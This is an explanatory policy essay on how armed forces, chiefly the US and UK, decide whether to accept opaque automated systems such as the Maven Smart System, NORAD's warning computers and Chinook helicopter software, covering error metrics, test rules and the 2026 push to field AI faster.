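# Acceptance testing of opaque automated systems in military use

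## What it means to accept a system that cannot be fully explained

A buyer or other responsible authority uses acceptance testing to decide whether to take a system into service, restrict its use or refuse it. Armed forces test helicopters, radars and software in this way. The decision is harder when the system is opaque, meaning that the authority cannot fully explain its outputs. Even with good trial results, the official must then decide without anyone to ask why the system gave the answers it did.

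William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system may give acceptable answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and that the same logic may later produce a disastrous answer. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, with the required level depending on the system's purpose and the consequences of failure. That judgement is important because commanders may assume that they can lawfully use the equipment their state issues to them, within its stated limits.

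Acceptance has become a pressing question in the United States, where more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, an AI platform for intelligence and targeting (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). During the war with Iran, the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), testified to Congress that the question about AI-enabled warfare was no longer "whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, instead raise the acceptance question, which is whether the department can evaluate systems before deploying them. Heavy wartime use is evidence that people find a system useful, but it is weak evidence of how often the system's recommendations are right.

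### Where the opacity comes from

Opacity has three sources: logic that a model learned from data, code or data that a supplier withholds, and interactions too complex to trace.

Learned logic is a newer reason that a system cannot be fully explained. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and an engineer who has the code can read them. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI in the US military, contrasts this with systems that derive their logic from patterns in training data. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which the Maven Smart System later grew, brought this kind of software to the battlefield in 2017 to identify objects in drone video. Allen (2017) describes it as the department's first attempt to use deep learning, which trains layered networks of adjustable numbers,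 in a combat theatre. People labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, but nobody wrote a rule for what a truck looks like from the air. The network learned this from the images and stored it in its numbers, and reading them all would not explain why it made a particular detection.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into combat trials. An official can learn from that figure roughly how often the algorithm was right, but not which of its future detections will be wrong.

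Withheld code is a much older problem. In 1995 the British Ministry of Defence ordered eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters from Boeing without securing access to the source code, the human-readable text of their software. The helicopters arrived in 2001, but without the code the ministry could not show that the cockpit software met British airworthiness standards. The Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD’s Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) found the aircraft still in their hangars, and the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 helicopters* put the cost of buying them and making them usable at about £422 million. The software's logic was written down and someone at the supplier could presumably have explained it, but the ministry had not obtained the right to see the code. Aviation Week's *U.K. Stung By Pentagon Move To Withhold F-35 Codes* reported that partner nations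 in the F-35 fighter programme met the same obstacle when the Pentagon announced that it would not give them the aircraft's core software.

The third source, complexity, can leave even an owner with full access unable to explain a failure. On 9 November 1979 the computers of NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, falsely showed a mass Soviet attack because simulated data had got into the live system. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, a technician had loaded a training tape, and the computer sent its contents to the main warning centres. NORAD owned the machines, but after four months of tests and analysis its commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not replicate the precise mode of failure. He left open whether the cause was human error,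 computer error or both.

That system had entered service only two months earlier. The Air Force accepted it in September 1979 even though Congress's auditors, the GAO, had alerted it to serious problems in the system's development. Several significant warning failures followed. This sequence shows that an authority can accept a system against explicit advice, though it does not prove that the defects the auditors found caused the failures.

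Failures in complex systems can sometimes be explained. When false warnings appeared again on 3 June 1980, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration and reproduced the error three days later. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced it to one faulty chip in a communications unit, which randomly replaced zeros with twos in the fields for the number of missiles launched. The computer scientist David Parnas thought the general problem could not be solved for a system as large as a national missile shield. He resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative in June 1985 and explained, in essays that became *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, why the Initiative's software would not be trustworthy.

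*How the machine thinks*, an article on spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, divides opacity slightly differently, into deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy and the character of machine learning itself. Secrecy and machine learning also apply to military buyers. Illiteracy matters less to a defence ministry, which can hire engineers. Complexity belongs on the list because skilled engineers with every document available still could not say what had happened in November 1979.

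What the official can do depends on the kind of opacity. A better contract can get access to withheld code, and patient replication may expose a hidden interaction, but neither will turn a learned model into a set of readable rules. A buyer with full access to such a model still faces the problem of explaining it. A single product can also combine all three kinds of opacity, and Boothby asks whether several linked AI systems might form a whole that nobody can explain, even if each part can be explained on its own.

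### Weapons, decision aids and the tests they need

The consequences of an unexplained error depend on what happens between the system's output and its effect. Once a crew has switched on an automated weapon, it can select and engage a target with no further human decision. A decision aid recommends, ranks or classifies, while a person formally decides. The Maven Smart System is a decision aid by this definition. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that Maven's models mark possible targets on a screen, and that users check these targets and compare ranked strike options. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* adds that the chain of command approves the strike.

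The distinction between an automated weapon and a decision aid is less clear than the definitions suggest. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, crews of the Patriot air-defence system can engage ballistic missiles in either automatic or manual mode. The same equipment can thus be a weapon or a decision aid, depending on the mode selected. Even when a person formally has the authority to decide, they may approve every recommendation unread, and the machine's errors then reach the target as surely as they would from an automated weapon. The decision to accept or refuse a decision aid should therefore cover the software together with the people who will use it.

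Armed forces divide their tests into developmental and operational ones. A developmental test shows whether a system meets its specification while engineers are still building it. An operational test shows whether the system works in its mission, with typical users and realistic conditions. For a program that looks for missile launchers in drone images, a developmental test might run it on a stored set of images and count the launchers it finds. An operational test would give it to analysts on a night shift, with haze over the target area and a commander asking for an answer, and would count what the analysts and the program together got right. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used its exercises as operational tests of the Maven Smart System. These began with basic simulations and, CSET reports, ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

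Engineers draw a related distinction between verification, which checks whether the supplier built the system to its specification, and validation, which checks whether the system is fit for its purpose. Developmental tests mostly serve verification and operational tests mostly serve validation, though the match is loose. The two can give very different results, as the Chinook Mk3 shows. A National Audit Office press notice of 2008 recorded that the helicopters had never flown on operations because their software did not meet British military airworthiness standards, even though Boeing had fulfilled its contractual obligations. The Public Accounts Committee made the narrower claim that the ministry could not show that the software met the standards. On that account, the aircraft were unusable even though the code may have been sound.

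Verification is especially hard for learned models. An engineer can specify how a fuel pump should behave at a given pressure, but nobody can fully specify what a missile launcher looks like from every height, in every light and under every kind of camouflage. The specification therefore tends to become a required score on a set of images. A supplier can meet this requirement without showing that the images resemble the place where the armed force will fight.

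### Two kinds of error

A score can also conceal which mistakes a system makes. Suppose the launcher program examines 100 images, of which 10 contain a launcher.

| | Launcher present | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program reports a launcher | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Program reports nothing | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The 4 images in which the program reported a launcher that was not there are false positives. The 2 launchers it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of its positive reports that are correct, here 8 of 12, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of real launchers that it finds, here 8 of 10, or 80 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is much higher at 94 per cent, but a program that never reported a launcher, and so found none, would still score 90 per cent on the same images.

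Precision also depends on how rare the targets are. If the same program searches 1,000 images that contain 10 launchers, it still finds 8, but at the same false-alarm rate it also flags about 44 of the 990 empty images. Precision falls to about 15 per cent, although the program has not changed. Targets can be even rarer in combat. In the first thirty days of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to Defense Science Board figures cited by Brookings.

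In targeting, a false positive can kill civilians or friendly troops, such as the two British airmen who died when a Patriot battery mistook their Tornado for a missile. A false negative leaves a real launcher free to fire, which may kill the troops or city residents it was aimed at. After the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, critics at a Washington hearing warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

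Most detectors have an adjustable threshold that trades one error for the other. A lower threshold finds more launchers but raises more false alarms. Hart and Goldwater described the same tension in missile warning, where the sensors had to catch every launch without swamping their users with irrelevant reports. The United States chose sensitivity, and in 1979 its command posts held 1,544 routine conferences on sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and another 78 on detections that might have threatened North America. None involved an attack, so nobody could measure the system's recall in the one case for which the country had built it. An official who accepts a detector also accepts its threshold, and with it a judgement about which error is worse, so the acceptance papers ought to state that judgement.

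### Where a safeguard could stop an error

Interpretability, behavioural testing and operator training are safeguards that act at different moments and might catch an opaque system's errors. One such error would be a model treating sand as a sign of a launcher because most launchers in its training images stood on sand.

Behavioural testing judges a system by its outputs on chosen inputs, without looking inside it. Testers could show the program an ordinary lorry on sand and a launcher on grass, and its answers would reveal the fault before anyone signed, but only if the testers thought to vary the background. They know what each image shows, so they can count misses as well as false alarms.

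Interpretability covers both methods for finding out why a model gives its outputs and how well people can understand them. An analyst might find that the program relies more on the ground around the vehicle than on the vehicle itself. The analyst could discover this before acceptance, even if the program had given the correct answer for every test image, which is the situation that worries Boothby. An operator could also discover it in service, if the screen shows what a recommendation is based on and the operator sees only sand.

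Operator training takes effect last, when a recommendation is on the screen. A trained operator may doubt it, check it against another source and refuse it. The refusal stops one wrong strike but does not change the model. Training also works mainly against false positives, since an operator cannot refuse a recommendation that never appears. With an automated weapon, the operator may have no chance to refuse, and training can then affect only the earlier choices of when and where to switch the weapon on.

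The false alerts of 1979 and 1980 tested this last safeguard. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable and that "human safeguards" would contain them, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. They did so on 3 June 1980, when duty crews judged the data false within minutes because the sensors themselves reported no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts saw different figures. The crews could check the sensors only because some sensor data reached them by a route that bypassed the faulty chip. Bomber crews had already started their engines by the time the duty crews reached that judgment.

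## Who decides, and what evidence the rules require

In the United States, engineers, testers and buyers share the decision to accept a weapon or a targeting program. For some autonomous weapons, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials also take part. The amount of evidence they must see depends on how the Pentagon has classified the system, and systems in the class that covers decision aids never go to the senior officials.

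### The American route

An autonomous weapon that needs every approval goes through five steps.

| Step | Evidence | Who approves or reports |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review before formal development | Design, test plans, preliminary legal review | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Developmental test | Performance against the specification | Under secretary for research and engineering approves the test strategy of the largest programmes |
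| Operational test | Performance with trained operators in realistic conditions | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the plans and reports on the results of programmes under the director's oversight |
| Senior review before fielding | Test results, training, final legal review | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
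| Fielding | Test reports and remaining risks | The acquisition official in charge of the programme |

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the rules for operational tests. A service's own test agency runs the trials. It must use a version of the system that represents what troops will receive, give it to trained operators and include extreme conditions where these are relevant to operations. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who advises the defence secretary, chooses which programmes to oversee and reports on them independently of the services. The director's report informs the fielding decision, but an acquisition official can go ahead even if the report is unfavourable, much as the Air Force accepted NORAD's computers in 1979 despite the auditors' warnings.

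Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out the two senior reviews. In the first, the three officials review the design and plans, checking, for instance, that the weapon would break off an engagement or request operator input if it could not finish within the time and area its commander intended. For the second, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action against it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The officials must also verify that trained operators can readily understand the controls, that a legal review is complete, and that someone is monitoring for changes in the data, the environment or the weapon's use that could make it fail.

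The directive attaches no numbers to these requirements. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, and the directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive contains none. The three signatories therefore have considerable freedom to judge what is acceptable for each weapon.

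They have similar freedom to interpret the rule on explanation. Designers must use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain to an "appropriate" degree. For a learned model, a supplier could try to meet this requirement by documenting where the training data came from and how engineers built the model, without being able to explain any particular detection. An opaque system can probably pass the review on that reading. A stricter reading, under which someone must be able to explain each output, would exclude most deep learning from weapons, and nothing else in the directive suggests its drafters wanted that.

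### What escapes the senior review

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. The policy requires senior approval for some of these weapons and exempts others.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, need no senior review. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt when they defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against materiel (objects rather than people). For bases and crewed platforms, this exemption covers attacks that are too fast or too numerous for ordinary control. A last exemption covers weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

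A Patriot battery in automatic mode appears to fit the defensive exemption, since it protects an installation against missiles while a crew watches and can intervene. Treating such weapons differently is reasonable because a crew facing a salvo may have no time to select each target. But a Patriot battery killed the two British airmen in 2003, so a defensive purpose and a supervising crew are not evidence of a low error rate. Exempt weapons must still go through developmental and operational tests, but they skip the additional review by three officials from outside the programme.

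Decision aids can avoid senior review for two reasons. The Department of Defense applies the directive only to weapon systems, so a stand-alone program such as the Maven Smart System would seem to fall outside it. If similar software is part of a weapon, the directive classes finding targets, cueing them to an operator and prioritising them as semi-autonomous functions, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. The weapon then has to meet the directive's testing rules, but no senior official has to review it. The classification depends on who formally selects the target, even if that person approves every recommendation without reading it.

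CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring the review closer to the source of the error than the present rule does, because the software may misidentify a target long before anyone chooses a munition. But the proposal would be hard to limit, since maps, weather forecasts and intelligence databases also shape strikes, and three senior officials could not review them all. A narrower rule might cover only software that nominates or ranks targets, whichever weapon is used against them.

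Newer products make the boundary harder to draw. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation and propose courses of action to a commander. It is unclear where these agents fit in the department's categories.

Even for weapons, the category depends on intended use as well as engineering. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission themselves, but in 2023 the defence company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to engage. The drones count as semi-autonomous as long as they have no mode in which the military intends them to select and engage targets alone. A change of procedure could move them into the class that needs senior review, even if their software stayed the same. The department addresses this by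 making commanders responsible for keeping weapons within their approved use, but this works only if someone notices that practice has changed.

A related problem arises when an operator selects a group of targets. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but not a general class, such as one model of tank. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm searches the area for individual tanks, it must identify which ones belonged to the original group, and the operator's selection no longer determines which tanks it attacks. A weapon classified as semi-autonomous might therefore behave autonomously in the field, and testers would discover this only if they let the targets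 move.

Officials in the acquisition system first decide whether a weapon needs the review. Acquisition guidance must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. A working group drawn from the main Pentagon offices can advise on whether the review applies, but only when a service or agency asks. If a weapon does need the review, any of the senior reviewers can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it in cases of urgent military need.

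Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this waiver and for leaving key terms ambiguous. It also noted a 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, seven years after the first version of the directive. The services may have avoided building weapons that needed the review, or the exemptions may have been wide enough to cover everything they built. In either case, the review had little record of stopping unsuitable weapons, and the ordinary tests had to catch most errors.

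### What testers must show about a learned model

The most detailed requirements for those tests are in DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual applies to AI-enabled systems in general, so it covers decision aids that the weapons directive leaves out.

The Department of Defense divides the data for a learned model into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second, which is drawn from the same population. They share the third with the testers so that both sides measure the finished model in the same way. Only the testers hold the fourth, the independent test set. It must share no items with the other sets, and it must represent real operations, with both familiar and unfamiliar examples and some allowance for false or corrupted inputs. It may contain synthetic data.

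An independent test set could expose the launcher program's reliance on sand, which images from the developer's own sandy collection would hide. Keeping the set secret also prevents a supplier from improving its score by training on the test, deliberately or by accident.

Two short documents accompany the data and the model. A data card records where the data came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is for. A model card lists the model's intended use, limits and measured performance under various conditions. An official can use the cards to spot a mismatch, such as a detector trained only on desert images that a commander wants to use in a northern forest. The cards depend on the developer's honesty and knowledge, so the manual also tells testers to seek contract terms that give them the underlying data and trained models.

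Testers have to report precision and recall as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone can be misleading when targets are rare. They also have to evaluate interpretability, but the manual sets no pass mark for it. One test agency could comply by asking operators whether the displayed reasons made sense, and another by having engineers examine the model's internal workings, but their results would not be comparable.

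Testers must also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, both within its operating conditions and when it leaves them, and whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. For example, a tester could show an operator a hazy image, ask what the system will report and compare the prediction with the system's answer. An operator who usually predicts correctly has a useful understanding of the system, even if no engineer can explain the numbers inside it. Expecting a correct answer every time does not show that understanding, even if the system's average score is high.

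The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The department promised to extend it once test procedures for these systems had matured. Under the manual, testers should still plan for "hallucinations", the false or nonsensical output for which generative models are best known. A generative system that the department acquires through its normal process must still undergo operational testing under the general instruction, but its testers have no binding equivalent of the rules on independent data, model cards or user prediction.

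This omission was a reasonable admission in December 2024 that the methods were not ready, but it has become more serious as the department has moved towards using the excluded systems. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the department announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks.

### Pressure to field faster

On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. He told the department's chief AI office to arrange for new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill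 chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The project therefore puts the kind of AI excluded from the test manual close to the use of force.

The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas in which officials must eliminate "blockers" to rapid fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that do not come from statute. It cannot waive the duties of the operational test office that Congress has written into law. The test manual and Directive 3000.09 are departmental policy, so under the strategy's wording the board could presumably waive parts of them. However, the directive says that only the deputy secretary can waive its senior review.

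Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". There is a serious case for this view. Commercial models improve quickly, so by the end of a long test, the approved model may be worse than one already on the market. Troops who wait for a better system keep using older methods, which also lead to mistakes. The department also expects to learn more by giving systems to operators and collecting feedback within days than by studying them for years. Such field experiments can reveal problems that laboratory tests would not.

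But Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, and the balance is likely to differ between uses. Someone who asks a language model to draft a supply request can usually see whether the draft is wrong. A targeting cell may never learn that it missed a launcher, or may learn only weeks later that it struck the wrong building. User feedback is therefore least likely to reveal the most serious errors. The strategy's measures of success are deployment speed, the length of operational cycles, use and effect on the mission, none of which is an error rate. An acceptance test that compared the new system with the method it would replace would provide evidence about both risks.

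The office that should provide an independent view of such tests is shrinking. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that left the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation with 30 civilian staff, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. The services' own agencies can still run trials, but a smaller office must oversee fewer programmes or examine each one less closely, so more of the evidence will come from the organisations that want the system.

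President Trump issued further orders on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment but also requires rigorous testing of the AI they adopt. The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for national security AI. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. These measures could fill part of the gap the 2024 manual left for generative AI. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may not be able to judge them.

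The memorandum requires agencies to assure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is a demanding standard for a learned model. Explainability is not on the list, so an agency could satisfy the memorandum with behavioural evidence alone. The 2023 directive at least calls on designers to provide technology that relevant personnel can explain.

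The directive's next version may keep or drop that request. The memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best public guide to the senior review. The test manual may also change, because the January strategy requires the chief AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy.

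Senator Gallego (2026), a critic of the accelerated timetable, warned in a letter to Hegseth that a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident could lead a host country to withdraw access to its bases or airspace. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. If Gallego is right, a short test could take away some of the military advantage that speed was meant to give the United States. The argument is plausible, but the letter cites no case in which this happened. Gallego also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by recommendations from decision aids, systems that the senior review no longer covers.

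In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the policy's senior review into statute and specify criteria for testing. A board that can waive only non-statutory requirements could then no longer waive the review. According to Liang, the bill would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For a learned model, the record could include the sensor image, the output and the model version, but not a readable chain of reasons, because there would be none to record. Investigators could still run the same image through the same version again, which NORAD's engineers could not do for the false attack of November 1979.

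The Senate text requires the operational test office to ensure that the covered systems work in realistic conditions, in the same year that the Pentagon proposed cutting most of the office's budget. The House committee's version requires the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but gives less detail and leaves the department more discretion over how to do so. When Liang wrote in the summer, it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law.

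### Legal reviews and practice elsewhere

Many other countries' rules start from a legal duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but its own policy requires a legal review before the defense department acquires or modifies autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons.

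A legal review has a different purpose from an acceptance test but relies on its results. The law forbids weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military objective. For an automated weapon, a lawyer can hardly apply that rule without knowing how often the weapon mistakes a bus for a tank, and in what conditions. A test report that gives only average accuracy helps little, because the weapon may be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful in a town. Article 36 does not set an error rate or prescribe a test. Whether a decision aid counts as a "means or method of warfare" is also debatable, so the treaty may have a similar gap to the American rules.

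Britain carries out Article 36 reviews, and in November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published a broader policy, JSP 936, on "dependable" AI. The policy applies to AI across defence and makes senior officers responsible for AI use within their organisations. It therefore covers any British decision aid that contains AI, whether or not anyone classifies the aid as a weapon. This makes it a better fit for software that influences strikes without firing anything. As with the American directive, however, its effectiveness depends on the evidence that officials ask for before they sign.

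Outsiders can seldom check that evidence, because Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their reviews. China and Ukraine are parties to the protocol and owe the same legal determination as Britain, but neither has to disclose how it reached one. Public accounts of recent weapons often concern what they can do. Just Security describes how Ukrainian drones in Operation Spiderweb, a strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, could continue towards their targets after losing radio contact. That description does not cover the trials that persuaded Ukraine to use them. Analysts and the manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone disagreed even on whether it had operated autonomously in Libya.

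Israel is not a party to the protocol, but journalists have described one of its acceptance decisions in unusual detail. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that about two weeks into the Gaza war the army had approved wide use of Lavender, a program that marked people as suspected militants. The officers said staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred of the program's selections by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The army disputed the account and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the officers were right, the check measured the program's precision, with about one selection in ten wrong, but not how many militants it missed. The result also depended on the checkers' own judgement of who was a militant, and it did not show how many of the wrong selections an operator would have stopped.

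## Getting access to the code, the data and the model

The officers who reportedly checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand were judging the program by its outputs. An army that writes its own software can also inspect the code, the data and the model whenever it chooses, while a buyer can inspect only what the supplier allows. The buyer and supplier usually agree on that access in the contract, long before the first test.

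### What each level of access allows

| Access | What a tester can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Count errors on chosen inputs | How close each decision was |
| Internal scores | Compare confidence with results; try other thresholds | Why a score is high or low |
| Model weights | Run, copy and freeze the exact model | What the model learned from |
| Training data | Look for gaps, wrong labels and overlap with the test | What the model took from the data |
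| Source code | Read the written rules and the steps around the model | Logic that the model learned |

A tester who has only the outputs can establish that the launcher program found 8 of 10 launchers and raised 4 false alarms. Internally, the program gives each possible detection a score, often between 0 and 1, which a threshold turns into a yes or a no. If the threshold is 0.5, a tester who has the scores might calculate, without running the program again, that a threshold of 0.3 would have found 9 launchers and raised 15 false alarms. The tester can also check how often detections with a given score are correct. If only six in ten detections with a score of 0.9 are correct, an operator who reads the score as a probability will trust the program too much.

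The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. A tester who has them can run the model thousands of times on government computers, without the supplier watching, and can later confirm that the version in the field is the one that passed. Analysts can also study the weights for clues to how the model reaches its answers. The training data and code are no substitute for the weights, because random steps in training make results hard to reproduce, as *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) points out.

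Access to the training data can show a tester that a score is inflated because the test reused training examples. For example, a developer might have trained a program on 300 of the 1,000 images in a test. If the program gets all 300 right but only 490 of the other 700, it scores 79 per cent overall but 70 per cent on the images it was not trained on. Without the training data, a tester could calculate only the overall score.

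The source code of a learned system covers the steps around the model, such as resizing the image, applying the threshold and converting a position in the picture into map coordinates. This code is still worth reading, because a mistake in the coordinate conversion could send a weapon to the wrong building even after a correct detection.

In research for the Pentagon's test office, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues explored ways to evaluate systems when testers have little or no detailed understanding of the algorithms inside (*Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Continuously Evolving*, 2023).

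### The Chinook Mk 2: released without verification

Two British helicopter programmes show how hard verification can be even with conventional software. Both cases concern flight systems, not targeting.

In 1990 the Ministry of Defence placed a £143 million contract with Boeing to upgrade 32 Chinook helicopters to the Mk 2 standard. In the new version, a computer controlled the fuel flow to the two engines. The ministry's test centre at Boscombe Down wanted to verify the computer's software by static code analysis, which looks for faults in a program's text without running it. According to the National Audit Office's *Accepting equipment off-contract and into service* (2000), the analysis took up about a tenth of a trials programme that cost about £1 million.

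The software firm EDS-SCICON did the analysis and sorted the anomalies into four categories. It expected well-developed software to have very few or no anomalies in the most serious category. After checking 18 per cent of the code, it had found 21 in that category and 154 in the next. It then stopped because the way the programmers had written the software made it unsuitable for full verification by this method.

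The testers therefore had the code but could not verify it. In October 1993 Boscombe Down told the ministry that it could not recommend releasing the helicopter, because the software posed an "unquantifiable risk", and that a rewrite was essential. The ministry disagreed, on the grounds that static code analysis was Boscombe Down's own policy and had no support in the Defence Standards. It also relied on the equipment's design authority, which had reviewed the anomalies in its own design and judged that none affected airworthiness.

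The ministry released the Mk 2 in November 1993, with restrictions that Boscombe Down had recommended. According to *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011), crews had to make extra checks before flight, and the loaded helicopter could weigh no more than 18 tonnes, so that it could still land safely if one engine failed. The weight limit reduced its load by 26.5 per cent compared with the original requirement, but 90 per cent of operations fell within it. The limit was a sensible precaution because it reduced the harm from a single engine failure whether or not anyone understood the cause, though it gave less protection against a fault that affected both engines.

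On 2 June 1994 a Chinook Mk 2 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. The cause remains in dispute. An RAF board of inquiry thought the pilots had most probably chosen too slow a climb to clear the high ground, but could not determine a definite cause. Two senior officers who reviewed the board's report found both pilots grossly negligent. In 2011 Philip and colleagues recommended setting that finding aside and agreed with the board that the evidence did not support a definite conclusion about the cause. The helicopter carried neither a cockpit voice recorder nor a flight data recorder.

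The evidence about the engine software is incomplete too. A minister told Parliament that the wreckage showed both engines working normally, which ruled out an engine shutdown or a sudden run-up in speed (Hansard, 2001). He also described two significant software changes from later in 1994, one to prevent shutdowns and one to prevent run-ups. The ministry had a separate legal dispute with Boeing and the engine maker, Textron Lycoming, over an engine that ran too fast in ground tests of pre-production software (Hansard, 1999). The civilian investigator who examined the wreckage found no malfunction likely to have contributed to the crash, apart from a possible fault in the radar altimeter, but he could not confirm that the helicopter had been serviceable before the impact. Neither the crash nor the absence of a proven fault shows whether the ministry was right to release the software.

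Unverified software may still be safe. The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded in 1998 that the Mk 2 fleet appeared to be operating reasonably safely and reliably. The ministry lifted the remaining weight restriction that September, after the manufacturer improved the software and a different kind of analysis increased confidence in it. But in 2000 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the ministry for the lack of independent verification and found its assurances about the software unconvincing.

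### The Chinook Mk 3: bought and then stored

The ministry was much more cautious with the eight Chinook Mk 3s. The same order included six Mk 2a helicopters, which the Public Accounts Committee says have flown satisfactorily since delivery. The Mk 3s were for special forces and needed more range, night-vision sensors and better navigation. The National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) explains that displays for the weather radar and other new systems would not fit into the existing cockpit. The Dutch air force had Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the ministry could not afford one, so it combined parts of the old analogue cockpit with new digital systems.

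The ministry assumed that it could make the safety case by pointing to the similar Dutch equipment, so the contract did not require anyone to analyse the software's code and documentation against British defence standards. The argument from similarity failed because the hybrid cockpit was unique.

The ministry accepted the helicopters from the contractor because they met the contract, but could not accept them into service. Pilots had to stay above 500 feet, keep clear of cloud, and fly by what they could see outside without relying on the flight displays, so the helicopters were useful only for limited trials. One of the main avionics contractors later offered access to some of the software data. The National Audit Office warned that the analysis would be slow and expensive and might still fail, because the older software did not suit the techniques for checking it.

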